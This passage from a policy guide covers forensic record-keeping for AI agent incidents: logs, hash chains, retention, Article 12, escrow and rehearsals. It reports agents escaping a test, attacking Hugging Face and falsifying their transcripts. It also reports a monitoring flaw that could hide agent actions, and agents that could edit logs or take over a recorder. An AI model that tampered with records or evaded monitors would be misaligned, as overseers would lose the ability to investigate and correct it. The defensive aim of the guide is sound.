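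The inquiry exposed other design choices. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car swerve or brake violently. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

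The software's data explained only part of the crash. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

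The investigators found that the system discarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and Uber corrected this fault by keeping those positions. They identified the fault without explaining why the classifier mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle, which would have meant studying the model's internals.

The NTSB's investigators needed a lot from Uber, including the recorded data, a playback of the sensor readings and an account of the design rules, which nobody could have worked out from the data alone. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists an Uber manager and a Volvo adviser as members of the group that examined the automation. Volvo's own modules had recorded the seconds around the impact, and their data matched Uber's on how the car had moved. They could not confirm the system's classifications, so the board depended on Uber for those. Uber also tested its own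 repair by running the crash data through newer software, and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### What an agent's record should hold

Uber's software worked in stages, so it could record "bicycle" as an intermediate result. A language model's activations have no such labels. The chain of thought is the nearest equivalent, but it may leave out a step that affected what the model did. An agent's record therefore has to be complete enough for staff to replay the incident and test for factors the chain of thought left out.

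| Part of the record | What it would settle at the housing agency |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, the task and the full text of everything the agent read | Whether vague wording or a planted command could have led to the deletion |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the database tool removed more than the agent requested |
| Chain of thought | Whether the agent noted that the files might be originals |
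| Versions and settings of the model, harness and tools | Whether a supplier changed something overnight, and what to replay |
| Exact times, all from one clock | Whether the second office's files arrived before the deletion |
| Identity of the agent, the run and whoever delegated the task | Which agent acted, and at whose request |
| The person responsible, the permissions in force and any approval | Who allowed a mass deletion without a clerk's consent |

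*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working design that covers most of this. For each action, the design records the tool call the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so staff could see at once whether the harness had altered the call. It also records which automatic checks the action passed and whether the agent was working in a test or live environment. The record of the environment would have helped investigators check the agent's account of the PocketOS deletion.

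Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the chain of thought out of their design because reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and because the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead asks developers to capture reasoning traces, including rejected plans. Capturing them is better for officials, because the text can reveal that an agent recognised a problem and carried on. The agency can store the text separately and let fewer people read it. The agency should check before it buys whether the supplier's contract forbids keeping it.

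When several agents share a task, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain of delegation at the time of each tool call, not just the final permission. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a log entry that links each call to the session, the plan and the permission it used. With such entries, an investigator could find out which calls used an administrator's password after the agent changed its plan.

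Structured records also partly answer the objection that nobody at a small agency could read them, because a clerk can filter a column without knowing how a model works. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched artificial logs for blocked actions and for delegated tasks. When they searched by labelled fields, every result was relevant. With an ordinary text search, only about one result in 77 was relevant for blocked actions and about one in 13 for delegated tasks. They designed both the logs and the questions, so real searches will be messier.

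### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with an administrator's password may be able to edit its own log, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified some of their transcripts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

One standard protection is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different string. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

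*prev*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

If the agent rewrites entry 500 to hide a deletion, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches, so the agent has to rewrite that entry and every later one. If the agency emails the latest hash to its auditor every hour, the auditor can detect changes to anything logged before the last email, even if the agent has rewritten every later entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish such hashes on a public blockchain, so that two organisations in a dispute don't have to agree on a neutral party to hold them. They measured a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. They say a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for internal audits, which are all the housing agency needs.

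In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. But a hash chain cannot restore a deleted entry, so the agency also needs a copy of the log on another machine. The chain also cannot reveal an action that never reached the recorder, and an agent that takes over the recorder can add false entries from then on. The safest place for the recorder is a separate gateway that every tool call must pass through and that runs under an account the agent cannot use.

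Even large developers struggle to monitor everything their agents do. In October 2026, CNA reported METR's estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the same exercise found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

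Recording a system's actions takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, so a night of 10,000 actions would take about half a second longer and fill about five megabytes. Full transcripts need more space, but a year of nightly million-token transcripts, at roughly four megabytes each, would still fit on a cheap memory stick. Staff don't need to store activations, because specialists with the exact weights can recompute them.

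### How long to keep it

Logs should be kept for longer than the longest time that harm is likely to go undiscovered. Australia heard about the Medicare break-in almost three months after it happened, when logs kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. If the housing agency reviews each household's claim once a year, a wrongly deleted file might come to light only at the next review, and keeping logs for 13 months would cover that delay.

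Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs longer where agents handle money or do other risky tasks, even if nothing has gone wrong.

But a complete log is also a second copy of the claimants' private files. The agency can limit the danger by encrypting the content of each entry and leaving only the times, tool names and hashes readable. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, every entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This protection fails if a court orders the agency to hand over the key for a whole batch. The agency should therefore delete content it no longer needs and keep passwords out of the log from the start.

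### What Article 12 requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. The duty starts with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. From then, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

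The article specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to any match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, appliedAI Institute points out that the law does not specify what data to record. The article doesn't mention tool calls, chains of thought or software versions, or require protection against tampering. A supplier could meet much of the article and still be unable to explain the system's behaviour to the minister from its log.

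Technical standards may fill the gap. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, has sections on which events to log and how to store and protect them. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final. An agency that buys a system before the standards are final should include the table above in its contract.

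### A copy that still runs

Records let staff form theories about an incident, but staff need the same version of the system to test those theories. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose saving the evidence that disappears fastest first, covering the state of the running system, the text in the model's context, logs, the documents the model consults, model files and training records. The agency has to save everything a replay depends on, including the database as it was during the incident and the recorded replies from any outside services.

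With an open-weight model, the agency can keep all of this itself. Even a trillion weights take up only two terabytes, which cost about $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Running a model of that size is much more expensive. If each of the 25 graphics cards it needs rents for $3 an hour, a day of replays costs $1,800.

Only the developer of a commercial model can keep its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That helps future investigators, but preserving a model doesn't guarantee that anyone may run it. OpenAI kept the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, yet outside researchers could not use it. A customer should therefore ask the developer to promise to run the old version on request for a stated period after its withdrawal.

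### Deposit with a third party

A developer that goes bankrupt is unlikely to be able to keep its promises. Businesses that depend on ordinary software have long dealt with this risk through escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with an independent company that releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. A deposit for an AI system would also have to include the weights, the harness and instructions for running them, and somebody would have to test that the system runs from what was deposited.

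Developers of the most capable models can reasonably object that every extra copy is another chance for thieves. A stolen copy would give an attacker the model without its safeguards, and nobody could recall it. The developer could instead keep an encrypted copy on its own premises while a third party holds part of the key. Neither could then open the copy alone, but it would still be lost if the developer's servers were wiped. Depositing a full copy with a third party makes more sense for the smaller models that score claimants or borrowers, which are less dangerous if stolen and often come from firms more likely to fail.

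A less demanding measure is to deposit only a hash of the weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but an investigator who later receives a file can use it to check whether the file is the one the developer registered. It would not prove that the developer's servers were running that file during the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of a model's version among the field's open research problems.

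### Agent identifiers

When agents probed the US Department of Education's website, nobody could say for certain whose they were. If each request had carried an identifier, the department would have known whom to call that day. The identifier could work like a car's number plate, which lets the authorities trace the owner without showing the owner's name to everyone on the road. That would protect the privacy of people who use agents for everyday tasks.

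OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites cryptographically, so a site can verify where they came from. Most of the expense is in running a register and persuading developers worldwide to join it, since a signature costs almost nothing to produce.

Identifiers work best for agents that are behaving as intended. An agent that has escaped from a test may send its requests through a stolen machine, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Developers can partly address this by adding the signature where traffic leaves their network, since the agent cannot remove it there, but traffic that leaves by another route will still be anonymous.

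Identifiers are easier to set up inside an organisation. The agency can give each agent its own database account instead of a shared administrator's password. This takes a technician an afternoon, and the database log will then distinguish the agent's deletions from the staff's.

### Documentation for outsiders

The Tempe data would have been hard to interpret if nobody had explained that reclassifying an object erased its past positions. An agent's harness may have a similar rule, such as cutting old text from the model's input when the input grows too long. An investigator who doesn't know this might conclude that the agent ignored an instruction that was no longer in its input.

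Developers publish safety reports on their main models, and the AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems, but these documents seldom describe one customer's installation. The agency should write its own account of what the agent is for, what it can access, what each log field means, and what staff have changed and when. Ezell and colleagues also advise saving dated copies of the instructions for each tool, because suppliers rewrite their web pages.

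Two people might need a week to prepare a first version. Staff can test it by having a colleague from another department use it to find out who can stop the agent. Details that a supplier considers secret can go in a sealed annex for investigators.

### Access terms agreed beforehand

Negotiating access during an incident favours the developer, because the official has a deadline. Before an incident, she can settle who gets access, how soon, which versions of the system they may run and whether they can restart an agent from the middle of a transcript.

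Developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators quite deep access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research could see internal code and documents between 21 July and 11 August. A comparable exercise might therefore take a public body about six person-weeks of specialist work.

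The Straits Times reports that companies fear outside evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. In this case, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. That seems a reasonable condition for access to source code. The publication terms were worse, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The risk report, by contrast, stated that no unmarked redaction had been important to its conclusions. An official should insist on the right to make such a statement, because without it readers cannot tell whether the developer has removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

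### A standing team

Access to a system only helps if officials have people who can use it. A standing public team could read transcripts, run replays and examine a model's activations for any agency that needs help. It would need its own hardware and analysis models, since commercial models refused to process Hugging Face's attack logs.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models under voluntary agreements with developers, are the closest to such a team. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI's experts found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked harmless. By combining them with an attack on the agent itself, the experts could take over a user's session about half the time. This is the developer's account, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a flaw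 in its own product. Investigating an incident at a reluctant company is harder than testing a willing company's product, and it also requires a legal right of entry.

A team of ten might cost about $2.5 million a year at $250,000 each, including overheads. Renting 32 graphics cards all year at $3 an hour each would add about $840,000. Large cases would cost more. For example, the outside researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry received free model use that they valued at about $400,000. Small countries could share a team, as international aviation rules let one state hand an accident investigation to another.

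Such a team can use quiet months between incidents to test systems that agencies are about to buy, which also keeps its skills current. It may be harder to stop its best people from leaving for the AI companies, and a government that can't match those companies' salaries may have to rely on secondments from universities and nonprofits.

### Rehearsals

According to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, most mid-sized companies have rules on how long to keep records. They often lack proof that these rules cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A rehearsal would expose both problems before an incident.

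An agency can rehearse an incident on a copy of its database. One technician secretly plants a fault, such as a badly worded instruction, and lets the AI agent delete some test files. Her colleagues then have a morning to stop the agent, find the transcript, use it to trace 20 deletions, and brief whoever is playing the minister. Because the technician knows the cause, she can tell whether their explanation is right, which is rarely possible after a real incident.

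Governments have begun to hold larger exercises. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with other agencies and companies in June 2024. Discussions like this test who calls whom, but they can't reveal that a log is unreadable or that a backup won't restore. A practical exercise at the housing agency would take about five people one day, plus the cost of running the agent.

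### A minimum for a small agency

An agency that buys its AI systems can't preserve a commercial model or hire interpretability specialists, but it can do the following, mostly with staff and equipment it already has.

- Name a person who can cut off the agent at any hour, and a deputy, and keep their numbers on paper.
- Give the agent its own account, with no power to edit logs or backups.
- Copy the full transcript and the database log every night to a machine the agent cannot reach, and keep them for 13 months unless privacy law requires less.
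- Record the version and settings of the model, harness and tools with every run.
- Restore a backup at least once, to check that it works.
- Write a short guide to the agent that an outsider can follow.
- Require the supplier to provide an emergency contact, notice of updates, and the raw chain of thought or a plain statement that it will not provide it.
- Require the supplier to save its logs and the exact version within hours of a request, to run replays, and to let the agency share the results with public investigators.
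- Rehearse once a year.

A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for a small agency. Agencies can ask for changes together, or choose an open-weight model and keep their own copy. If neither is possible, the agency should limit the agent to actions that staff can undo, because the agency may never be able to explain why the agent took an irreversible one.
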